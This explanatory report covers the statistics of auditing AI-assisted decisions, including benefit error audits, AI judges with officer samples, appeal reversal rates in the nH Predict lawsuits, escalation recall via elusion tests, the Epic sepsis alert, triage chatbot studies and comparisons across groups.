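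### Food stamp audits in the United States

This has happened in one of the longest-running audits of benefit decisions. State agencies decide who receives food stamps, now called SNAP, under federal rules. Every month, each state draws a random sample of households that receive the benefit and a separate sample of cases it has refused or ended. State reviewers recheck the income and family circumstances of households in the first sample, usually by interviewing them and contacting employers or landlords. Federal reviewers then recheck a random part of the state's sample.

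The federal regulations combine the two sets of findings with a regression estimate:

$$\hat{e} = \bar{y} + b\,(\bar{x}_{\text{all}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sub}})$$

Here ȳ is the average error that federal reviewers found in their subsample, x̄_sub is the average that state reviewers found in the same cases, and x̄_all is the state reviewers' average for the full sample. The coefficient b measures how closely the federal and state findings vary together. The formula uses the federal findings to correct the state reviewers' mistakes, and the larger state sample to reduce the effect of chance.

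For fiscal year 2024, the government put the national payment error rate at 10.93% of benefits, counting both overpayments and underpayments. States whose rates stay well above the national average can owe the federal government money. Under a law passed in July 2025, states with rates of 6% or more are due to start paying part of the benefit costs in October 2027.

Penalties give states a reason to find fewer errors. In 2015, the Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported that states had used consultants and committees to re-examine cases where reviewers had found an error, aiming to lower the count. The federal re-check had not prevented this. The department published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016, and in 2017 Virginia, Wisconsin and Alaska paid to settle federal allegations about their figures. Such cases are another reason to have officers outside the claims department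 run the agency's audit.

### An AI judge for many files and officers for a few

Since officers' time is expensive, an agency may want a second AI to audit the decisions. The AI judge could read all 10,000 finished claims every month. Its own error rate is unknown, but the agency can estimate it from a random sample that the officers also decide. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023, which they called prediction-powered inference. For an error rate, the estimate is

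$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - J_j)$$

J is 1 if the AI judge marks a decision as wrong and 0 otherwise, and Y is the same for the officers. The first term is the share of decisions the judge marks as wrong across all N claims. The second is the average of Y − J over the n claims that both the officers and the judge have reviewed.

Suppose the judge flags 80% of wrong decisions and 5% of correct ones. It will flag 662 of the 10,000 claims, or 6.62%, about three times the real number of wrong decisions. In the officers' sample, the share of claims it flags should be 4.46 percentage points higher than the share the officers find wrong. Subtracting this difference from 6.62% gives the real rate, 2.16%.

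The estimate is right on average, but the judge may still not be worth using. If the judge raises many false alarms, the correction depends heavily on which claims are in the officers' sample. A later version of the method, by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight, much like the coefficient b in the food stamp formula. The margins below assume that the officers decide 1,000 claims and are always right.

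| AI judge | Claims marked as wrong | Margin, plain method | Margin, weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (officers only) | – | ±0.90 points | ±0.90 points |
| Flags 80% of errors and 0.5% of correct decisions | 222 | ±0.60 | ±0.56 |
| Flags 80% of errors and 5% of correct decisions | 662 | ±1.40 | ±0.81 |
| Flags 99% of errors and 58% of correct decisions | 5,889 | ±3.1 | ±0.89 |

With the plain method, a judge that flags 80% of errors improves the estimate only if it flags fewer than about 1.7% of correct decisions. The weighted method gives a bad judge almost no weight, so the judge does little harm, but the agency still pays for it and gains almost nothing.

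One AI judge produced results like those in the last row in an experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), reported in *Beyond Accuracy*. The researchers asked five language models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one, in which case the judge always had a review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied the accompanying account, from none to a detailed description of the checks an AI assistant had supposedly made.

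The judges caught at least 99% of the errors whichever account they read, and 98% of the time they named the requirement that the recommendation broke. But they also rejected correct recommendations, and more often when the account was more elaborate. The worst judge rejected 58% of correct recommendations when it saw no account and 96% with the most detailed one. Three models with downloadable weights accounted for most of this increase, while two Claude models from Anthropic barely changed.

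Part of the problem was that the judges couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name greatly reduced the false alarms, although some judges still rejected more correct work as the accounts grew longer. An agency could likewise label each payslip with the claimant's name and the month. But benefit files are longer than a handful of reviews, and the evidence of an error may be hard to find or missing, so the near-perfect catch rate may not carry over.

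The experiment gives the agency a reason to measure the judge's false alarms every month. If the AI that recommends decisions starts writing longer explanations, the judge may flag more claims even though the decisions are no worse. A correction based on last year's sample would then indicate a failure that hasn't happened. The agency also needs to choose the officers' sample at random from all the claims and hide the judge's verdicts from the officers.

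Sending the officers only the files that the judge flags would be a good way to find decisions to correct, because about a quarter of the 662 flagged claims would contain a real error, compared with one in 46 of all claims. But it would miss the 43 errors that the judge passed, and an agency that never checks unflagged files can't know whether it is missing 43 errors or 430.

### Appeals and the nH Predict lawsuits

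Appeals, like audits, require someone to decide a claim again, but the agency has to pay for appeals anyway. The reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that are overturned, is therefore cheap to calculate. It can't replace the audit's error rate, because claimants choose whether to appeal, so appealed decisions are not a random sample.

Lawsuits over an algorithm called nH Predict show how little a reversal rate can reveal. The algorithm predicts how long a patient leaving hospital will need care, for example in a nursing home, by comparing the patient with a database of six million earlier patients. naviHealth, which is owned by UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, developed it. The estate of Gene Lokken and seven other plaintiffs are suing over decisions to stop or refuse payment for such care under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health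 insurance for older Americans.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The plaintiffs describe the reversal rate as a 90% error rate, but it covers only the denials that patients challenged (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

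Suppose both numbers are right, and that every appeal reached the correct result. Out of 100,000 denials, patients appealed 200 and won 180. Nobody re-decided the other 99,800. If all of those were correct, only 180 denials were wrong, or about 0.2%. If all of them were wrong, the total is 99,980, or nearly 100%. In general, if patients appeal a share a of denials and win a share r of those appeals, the error rate e among all denials must satisfy

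$$ar \;\le\; e \;\le\; ar + (1-a)$$

Narrowing the range requires knowing how people who appeal differ from those who don't. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But some of the sickest patients can't appeal. In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated nH Predict for the health news site STAT, in articles reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. An executive at a New York hospice told them that "the appeal outlasts the beneficiary" and that appeals can take up to two and a half years.

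The two figures also come from different sources. The plaintiffs base the 90% on "information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but don't know first-hand. For the 0.2%, they cite *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organisation. It covers plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov, not Medicare Advantage plans. The HealthCare.gov insurers upheld 59% of the denials that customers appealed.

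Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. The American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for advance approval of treatment that year. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. These figures cover every insurer and many kinds of treatment, so they aren't an estimate for nH Predict. Even with so many more appeals, they are consistent with an error rate from 9% to 98%.

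A random sample gives a much more definite answer than appeals do. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services sampled 250 denials of advance approval that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. After having experts examine the files, the inspector general estimated in a 2022 report that 13% of such denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. This is compatible with a reversal rate of about 80% on appeal, because the patients who appeal may be mostly those the insurer wrongly refused. Doctors may also send missing records with an appeal, so a denial that was reasonable at the time can be reversed.

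The result of an appeal is also not always a good reference standard. Ross and Herman describe Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in 2020 and still needed a hoist to move when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her nursing home. She lost her first two appeals. In November, more than three months after she entered the home, a judge ruled that the insurer should pay in full. An auditor who relied on the result of the second appeal would have recorded the denial as correct.

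### The insurer's response and the state of the case

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth denies the allegations, including the 90% error rate and the claim that it relies on patients not appealing. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that qualified physicians, not AI, decide whether care is medically necessary (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

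The plaintiffs' account of the human review rests largely on STAT's reporting. According to Ross and Herman, internal documents show that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm predicted. Former employees said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target. UnitedHealth denies the plaintiffs' version of this too. If the reporting is right, then for many patients an appeal may have been the first real check on the algorithm's prediction.

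No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. The judge dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims but let the case continue. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict and staff pay and performance evaluations, but not the algorithm's source code. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a class of patients, and a trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because at a hearing on 1 September the court extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026).

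Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. JoAnne Barrows and Susan Hagood's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) makes the same allegations about the 90%, the 0.2% and the 1% target. That case has not reached trial either. According to the *Scheduling Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, the plaintiffs told the court in May 2026 that they needed more time before asking to represent a class.

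The March order in the UnitedHealth case also covers the names of the staff involved in denials for 300 patients. If independent doctors re-decided 300 denials chosen at random, they could estimate the error rate to within about six percentage points, whatever the rate. Appeals can't provide that estimate, however many there are, because patients choose whether to file them.

### What reversal rates are still good for

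A reversal rate can rise because the agency makes more mistakes or because different people appeal. Suppose the benefits agency refuses 3,000 claims a month, and half of its wrong final decisions are refusals. Normally, 30% of the people it wrongly refuses appeal, as do 2% of those it rightly refuses. The agency then introduces a longer appeal form, which reduces these shares to 10% and 0.2%. If every appeal reaches the right result, the figures are:

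| | Wrong refusals | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working review | 108 | 90 | 32 | 36% |
| Failed review | 348 | 157 | 104 | 66% |
| Working review, longer form | 108 | 17 | 11 | 65% |

Managers can't tell from the reversal rate alone whether the review has failed or the form has become longer. The number of appeals helps, because it rises when the review fails and falls when the form is longer. But if the agency introduced the longer form just as its review failed, the number of reversals would hardly change from a normal month, and managers could miss the failure.

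A sudden change is still a good reason to investigate, especially if the agency hasn't altered its appeal process. Appeals can also disprove a claim. If the agency says it wrongly refuses at most 50 people a month, but 104 people refused in one month win their appeals on the evidence it already had, the claim is false, whatever happened to those who didn't appeal. But a low number of reversals can't prove the claim true. Reversals also reveal very little about wrong payments, because people who receive too much money have no reason to appeal.

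Individual reversals are often more useful than the reversal rate. If twenty claimants win because the AI counted an irregular payment twice, the agency can search for other claims with that mistake, repay those people and create seeded cases from it. Counting reversals also measures harm, since a person who wins after three months has still gone without the money for that time.

Outsiders may have little evidence besides appeal data. Since 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to publish their denial, appeal and overturn rates every year, as California Insider reports. In 2024, Centene and CVS Health reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed. A regulator could reasonably ask these companies why they reversed so many. It shouldn't conclude that they make more mistakes than an insurer with a lower overturn rate, because they may concede appeals more readily.

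An agency can learn what appeals miss by drawing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If officers re-decide 300 of these, they should find about eight wrong ones in a month when the review works and about 26 in a month when it has failed. In a month with the longer form and a working review, they should find about ten, so they could distinguish that month from the one with the failed review, even though the two have nearly the same reversal rate.

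## Escalation recall: finding the cases that should have been passed on

Some claims are too difficult for an ordinary caseworker. The claimant may have worked in three countries, or two separated parents may both say that a child lives with them. The benefits agency has specialists for such claims. Its software scores how likely each claim is to need a specialist, and if the score is above a threshold, a specialist makes the final decision after the caseworker's review. This escalation rule is also a control, and it has failed if too many claims that need a specialist never reach one.

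Some claims need a specialist, and escalation recall is the share of those claims that the agency escalates. Precision is the share of escalated claims that need a specialist. In a normal month the agency escalates 600 of its 10,000 claims, and 150 of those 600 need a specialist, so precision is 25%.

Dashboards usually show precision because measuring it takes almost no extra work. A specialist already reads every escalated claim and can record whether it needed escalation. Recall also depends on the other 9,400 claims, which no specialist has read. Recall is 94% if ten of those claims needed a specialist and 20% if 600 did, but precision is 25% in both cases.

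The agency has to write down which claims need a specialist before it looks for missed ones. It can list features, such as foreign income or disputed custody, that call for knowledge or authority caseworkers don't have. This works better than checking whether the decision was wrong, because a caseworker can guess right on a claim beyond their training or make a mistake on a simple one.

### The elusion test

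Lawyers have an established method for finding what a search has missed. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over documents that bear on the dispute, and it often finds them by running search terms or a trained model over hundreds of thousands of emails. The law firm Sidley explains that in an elusion test, the side that ran the search reviews a random sample of the "null set", which is the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers read and rejected. The elusion rate is the share of the null set that is relevant. For the agency, the equivalent is the share of non-escalated claims that should have been escalated.

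One judge ordered defendants to sample about 2,400 documents this way despite their objections to the cost, according to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*. In a patent dispute over neck-worn fans, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two more relevant ones, according to the decision on FindLaw. That rate implies about 490 missed documents in the whole set, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to nearly 1,800.

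The agency can run the same test. Officers with specialist training read a random 470 of the 9,400 non-escalated claims and find five that needed a specialist. The elusion rate is about 1.1%, which implies about 100 missed claims:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{150}{150 + 9{,}400 \times \frac{5}{470}} = \frac{150}{250} = 60\%$$

An elusion rate of 1.1% can make the rule look much better than it is. Only 250 of the 10,000 claims need a specialist, so the rate would be 2.5% even if the agency escalated nothing.

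The estimate is rough because the sample contains only five misses. The exact binomial interval, which is slightly more cautious than the Wilson interval, runs from 33 to about 230 missed claims, so recall is between 39% and 82%. Three months of samples with the same results would narrow that range to about 48% to 73%, provided nothing changed in the meantime.

Legal searches often give a narrower range for recall. In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, a guide for document-review specialists, reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 and estimate recall at 83% to 99%. They have found about 4,000 relevant documents, so even the highest plausible number of misses, 810, is a small part of the total. The agency's rule found only 150 claims, so 230 misses would be more than half of the total.

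The officers' mistakes distort this estimate, as they do in the error audit. If they wrongly judge that 1% of ordinary claims needed a specialist, the estimated recall falls from 60% to 44%. A senior specialist should therefore recheck every apparent miss.

The count of 150 also needs checking. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the null set can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked as relevant. If independent officers agreed that only 120 of the agency's 150 claims needed a specialist, recall would be 55%. As in the error audit, the officers should judge the claims without knowing which ones the software escalated.

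### Sampling near the threshold

Misses are probably most common among claims that scored just below the threshold, so the agency can review more of those. Suppose 1,000 claims fall in this band. The random sample of 470 included 50 of them, and four of its five misses were among those 50. The officers read another 300 claims from the band and find 24 more misses, which brings the total to 28 in 350. At that rate, the whole band contains about 80 misses. The other 8,400 claims, with one miss in the 420 sampled, contain about 20 more.

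The estimated recall is still 60%, but the range narrows from 39–82% to about 43–69%. If the officers had chosen the extra 300 claims at random from all 9,400 and found misses at the same rate as before, the range would have been about 44–78%.

The extra work near the threshold mostly rules out high values of recall. The low end of the recall range barely changes because it depends on the 8,400 low-scoring claims, where a single miss in the sample could mean anywhere from one to about 110 missed claims in total.

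An agency that sampled only the band would count 80 misses, report a recall of 65%, and never find the other 20. The error would be larger if the software gave confidently low scores to a whole type of claim it handled badly. *ELICITED* (2026) tested how well language models judge the urgency of emergency patients. It counted an error as severe if the model put a patient from the two most urgent of five levels into the two least urgent. The models' reported confidence was often no guide to these errors, although GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 did report lower confidence when they made them. The agency should therefore always draw part of its sample from the full range of scores.

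### Raised thresholds and full queues

A manager who sees a precision of 25% may conclude that specialists waste three-quarters of their time, and raise the threshold. Precision will probably improve, while recall falls:

| Threshold | Claims escalated | Needed a specialist | Precision | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1,600 | 230 | 14% | 20 | 92% |
| Current | 600 | 150 | 25% | 100 | 60% |
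| Higher | 300 | 110 | 37% | 140 | 44% |

Where the threshold should be depends on how bad a missed claim is compared with a needless escalation. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, apply the standard rule from decision theory, which is to escalate a case when the probability that it needs escalating exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of a needless escalation}}{\text{cost of a needless escalation} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

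If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless escalation, the agency should escalate any claim with more than a 1-in-11 chance (about 9%) of needing a specialist. In the band just below the current threshold, 8% of claims need one. Escalating the whole band is worthwhile if a miss is more than 11.5 times as bad as a needless escalation and the agency has enough specialists.

A shortage of specialists can raise the threshold without anyone deciding to raise it. Suppose claims double to 20,000 a month, but the specialists can still take only 600. If the software sends them the 600 highest-scoring claims, it escalates 3% of all claims instead of 6%, as with the higher threshold in the table. The specialists are as busy as before, and the precision of escalation rises from 25% to 37%. But missed claims rise from 100 to 280, and recall falls to 44%.

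Caseworkers can have the same effect if the agency lets them escalate claims by hand. Once they know the specialists are three weeks behind, they may pass on only the claims they are sure need a specialist.

The agency can get one warning of falling recall without a sample, by counting the escalated claims that needed a specialist. If that count falls from 150 to 75 while the number and mix of claims stay the same, recall has probably halved. But if the number of claims doubles, the count could rise from 150 to 220 even though recall has fallen, so the agency should compare the count with the total number of claims.

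### From escalation to protection

Escalating a claim doesn't protect the claimant unless the specialist then decides it correctly and in time. The share of claims that the control protects is therefore a product:

$$\text{protection} = \text{recall} \times P(\text{correct decision} \mid \text{escalated}) \times P(\text{in time} \mid \text{escalated, correct})$$

Suppose specialists correctly decide 90% of the 150 escalated claims that needed them, and 80% of those correct decisions arrive before the claimant misses a rent payment. Protection is then 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 43%, so the control protects 108 of the 250 claimants who needed a specialist. The agency has to measure both rates on those 150 claims. The specialists' accuracy on all 600 escalated claims would probably be too high, because the other 450 were easier.

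Improving one factor can worsen another. If the agency lowers the threshold and escalates 1,600 claims without hiring anyone, recall rises to 92%. But if the specialists take claims in order of arrival and can reach only 600 in time, at most about 38% of the escalated claims get a timely decision, and protection falls to about 31%. Taking the highest-scoring claims first would avoid much of this loss, although many of the extra claims would still wait too long.

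When AI agents fail, the problem has often been flagged but not fixed. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed it. The study included only failed runs, so it would have missed cases where a flag led to a successful repair. It therefore can't show how often flags work, but it does show that an organisation can't assume a flagged problem has been fixed.

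### The Epic sepsis alert

Hospitals need to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, early enough to treat it. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of the patient-record software many US hospitals use, repeatedly scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation (a test by people other than the developer) on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They could look for missed cases across all the stays, rather than in a sample, because the records let them identify sepsis whether or not the model had raised an alert.

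The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis. Recall was 33% and precision 12%. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites these figures as the reason for a further test in two Texas emergency departments. About one in 18 of the stays without an alert involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients the model caught had not received antibiotics in time, so the alert could have led to earlier antibiotics for at most 7% of the patients with sepsis.

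Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, arguing that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses. At that threshold, recall would have been even lower than 33%. The two sides also used different reference standards. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's definition relied on billing codes alone, which he considers too imprecise.

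A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients tested whether the model's warnings came early enough to help. The researchers calculated how often a patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who didn't, where 50% is no better than chance. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports 87% using scores from the whole stay, 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using only scores from before the first order for a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was partly picking up doctors' own suspicions, because its data included tests and treatments doctors had already ordered.

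Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, and it outperformed the original at all four. When they set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, precision was 13% to 26%, and the typical warning came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

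The threshold needed to reach 60% recall ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore have much lower recall without knowing it. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

The new version can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left patients who developed sepsis before then out of the 60% figure. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as misses lowers recall there to about 42%. A hospital that wants to know how many patients the alert protects has to include them, though it may be unfair to count them against the model, since they were already septic when they arrived.

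Hospitals also mute repeated alerts to spare their staff, which can hide a later, correct warning. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new version on 31,951 hospital stays without showing its scores to staff. It caught 62% of sepsis cases, typically two hours ahead, with a precision of 14.5%. They then assessed each score separately, as staff would see it. A score followed by sepsis within eight hours had a 62% chance of being higher than one that was not. That chance fell to 53% when they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one. They think early false alarms silenced the alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. The hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients, and doing so might have improved these results.

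### Emergencies and health chatbots

A chatbot that gives medical advice also escalates cases when it tells people to go to an emergency department. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its tool for health questions, in January 2026. That month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it with 60 written cases. Three doctors had agreed on the right advice for each: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. For some cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring answers. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race, gender and access to care.

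ChatGPT Health sent the patient to an emergency department in only 31 of its 64 responses to clear emergencies, a recall of 48%. These responses covered two conditions. It missed 28 of 32 asthma attacks and five of 32 cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In an additional set of classic emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, it missed none of 128. Recall across both sets is 83%. Neither figure estimates recall among real users, which depends on how often they have each kind of emergency.

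OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect typical use of ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model, according to Pulse Today. The researchers did not allow clarifying questions and required the chatbot to choose one of four letters.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much such rules matter by giving the same 60 cases to six other models. On the four cases behind the 48% figure, the models missed 17% of emergencies in the original format. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might write them and let the models answer freely, the models missed 50%. When the models had to answer the rewritten cases by choosing a letter, they missed 21%.

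The judges scored the advice in every free-text miss as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to see someone the same day, and to go to an emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. A doctor who checked some of the answers also disagreed that the asthma case clearly required emergency care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself and used only one of the 16 versions of each case. They withdrew their earlier claim that the format, rather than the models' ability, caused the failures. Their results still show that measured recall can change greatly with how researchers ask for and score an answer.

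Larger tests also found that models often recommend less urgent care in conversation than when they have to choose a category. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on 527 cases with a clear right answer. Claude Opus 4.7's advice was not urgent enough in 7% of cases when it had to choose a category and in 26% when it answered in conversation, while the share of overly urgent advice fell from 8% to 2.5%.

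A model may not ask questions even when it is allowed to. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) revealed patients' information in stages to 11 models. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 33.5% of answers, even when instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

Newer models do much better on the original emergencies. Yamin and colleagues report that models including Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94% to 100% of them. But these models also sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to an emergency department, compared with about 10% for ChatGPT Health. If one user in 100 had an emergency, a 12% false-alarm rate would mean about 12 needless visits for each necessary one.

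Much of the difference seems to come from the threshold. Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, the model that ChatGPT Health reportedly used, for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. Its estimates ranked the patients well. When they told the model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, it correctly referred roughly 50% more emergencies without more false alarms. But ChatGPT Health had missed more emergencies than a high threshold alone could explain, and the researchers couldn't test the original product because OpenAI had since changed it.

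To estimate recall in actual use, OpenAI would need to run its own elusion test. Doctors would read a random sample of conversations in which ChatGPT Health did not recommend emergency care and find out what happened to those patients afterward.

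## Comparing errors and control performance across groups

The agency's catch rate of 70% is an average over all claimants, so the review can work well for most people and hardly at all for the rest. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 monthly claims come from group A and 2,000 from group B, whose documents are in a language that few caseworkers can read. The AI is wrong on 4% of claims in each group. Caseworkers usually notice when the AI has misread a payslip that they can read themselves, but for group B they rely on a machine translation that often repeats the AI's mistake.

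| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Errors corrected | 260 | 20 | 280 |
| Errors missed | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Catch rate | 81% | 25% | 70% |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 77 | 19 | 96 |
| Wrong final decisions | 137 (1.7%) | 79 (3.95%) | 216 (2.16%) |

The review reduces the number of wrong decisions from 320 to 137 for group A but only from 80 to 79 for group B, so claimants in group B would be about as well off without it. The totals for the two groups combined are still the same as in a healthy month.

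The agency's seeded cases wouldn't reveal the problem either. If ten of the 50 imitate claims from group B, caseworkers should catch two or three of those and about 32 of the other 40. The total, about 35, is what the agency expects from a working review.

A random audit of 300 claims should contain about 1.8 missed errors from each group, even though the rate of missed errors is four times as high in group B, because group B has only a quarter as many claims. About one audit in six would contain no missed errors from group B. If the officers instead draw 600 claims from each group, they should find about 4.5 missed errors in group A and 18 in group B. A standard test for comparing two proportions would detect that difference in about four months out of five.

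Comparing catch rates in the same 1,200 files is a more sensitive test. Each group's sample should contain about 24 AI errors. Caseworkers would have corrected 19 or 20 of these in group A but only six in group B. The 95% interval for group B's catch rate is 12% to 45%, well below the claimed 70%. This comparison would reveal the failure nearly every month because it uses the errors caseworkers caught as well as those they missed.

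Seeded cases can do the same job with less work if the agency plants 25 for each group and sets a separate threshold for each group. If 12 or fewer catches trigger an alarm, a review that catches 70% of group B's errors would cause a false alarm in fewer than 2% of months, while a review that catches 25% would almost always trigger it. Group B's planted files have to contain documents in that group's language, or they would test the review that group A gets.

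### Which rates to compare at each stage

A gap between groups can arise in the AI's recommendations, the review, the escalation rule or the appeals process. The agency therefore needs a rate for each. The selection rate is the share of people who receive a particular outcome, such as a payment. The wrongful denial rate is the share of entitled people whom the agency refuses, and the wrongful approval rate is the share of people without entitlement whom it pays. If 70% of each group is entitled, a month might look like this:

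| Stage | Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation | Wrong recommendations | 4% | 4% |
| Human review | Catch rate | 81% | 25% |
| Human review | False override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Escalation | Escalation recall | 60% (120 of 200) | 60% (30 of 50) |
| Final decision | Selection rate (claims paid) | 70% | 70% |
| Final decision | Wrongful denial rate | 1.2% (68 of 5,600) | 2.9% (40 of 1,400) |
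| Final decision | Wrongful approval rate | 2.9% (69 of 2,400) | 6.5% (39 of 600) |
| Appeal | Refused claimants who appeal | 3.1% (74 of 2,399) | 2.7% (16 of 601) |
| Appeal | Reversal rate | 36% (27 of 74) | 31% (5 of 16) |

The AI and the escalation rule work equally well for both groups, so the gap in final decisions comes from the review. A manager who looked only at the selection rate would see no gap, because the 40 wrong refusals in group B nearly offset its 39 wrong payments. But the errors still leave 40 households without money they are owed, and 39 others may have to pay theirs back.

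The appeal figures are misleading too. Of the people wrongly refused, 27 of the 68 in group A appeal and win, but only five of the 40 in group B do, perhaps because the refusal letter explains the right to appeal in a language they can't read. Yet group B has a lower reversal rate, which wrongly suggests that the agency treats it slightly better.

### The four-fifths rule

US employers have long used a rule of thumb from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, to compare selection rates across groups. The employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.7, so it would have to look more closely at its selection process.

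The four-fifths rule is losing its official standing. In October 2026, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against job discrimination, had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review. The commission voted 2–1 on 8 December to rescind the selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). Employers can still be liable for disparate impact, which is harm to one group from a policy that applies to everyone. Organisations may also keep using the rule because it is easy to calculate.

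The main weakness of the ratio of approval rates as a control indicator is that it does not measure whether decisions are right. The benefits agency pays 70% of claims in both groups, a ratio of 1, even though its review fails group B.

The result also depends on whether the agency compares correct payments or wrongful refusals. The agency correctly pays 98.8% of entitled people in group A and 97.1% in group B, a ratio of 0.98, which passes easily. But it wrongly refuses entitled people in group B 2.4 times as often as those in group A. When nearly everyone gets the right decision, the ratio of success rates will be close to 1 even if one group's failure rate is several times the other's.

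A fixed ratio doesn't account for chance either. Suppose the true selection rate is 70% in both groups, but one group has only 20 people. Its observed rate will fall below four-fifths of 70% about one time in nine by chance. But if the agency paid 70% of claims in group A and 60% in group B, the ratio would be 0.86. This passes the rule, even though with 2,000 claims a month in group B, chance could hardly explain the gap, and about 200 fewer people would be paid each month than at group A's rate. The guidelines covered both problems and allowed for tests of statistical significance, but a dashboard that shows only the ratio omits those tests.

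### Small groups and many comparisons

Group B has 80 AI errors a month, but a group that files 100 claims a month has only about four. If caseworkers correct two of the four, the Wilson interval for the catch rate runs from 15% to 85%. Officers who re-decided every claim from this group for a year would still find only about 48 AI errors. If caseworkers had corrected half of those, the interval would be 36% to 64%, which is narrow enough to reject a reported catch rate of 70%.

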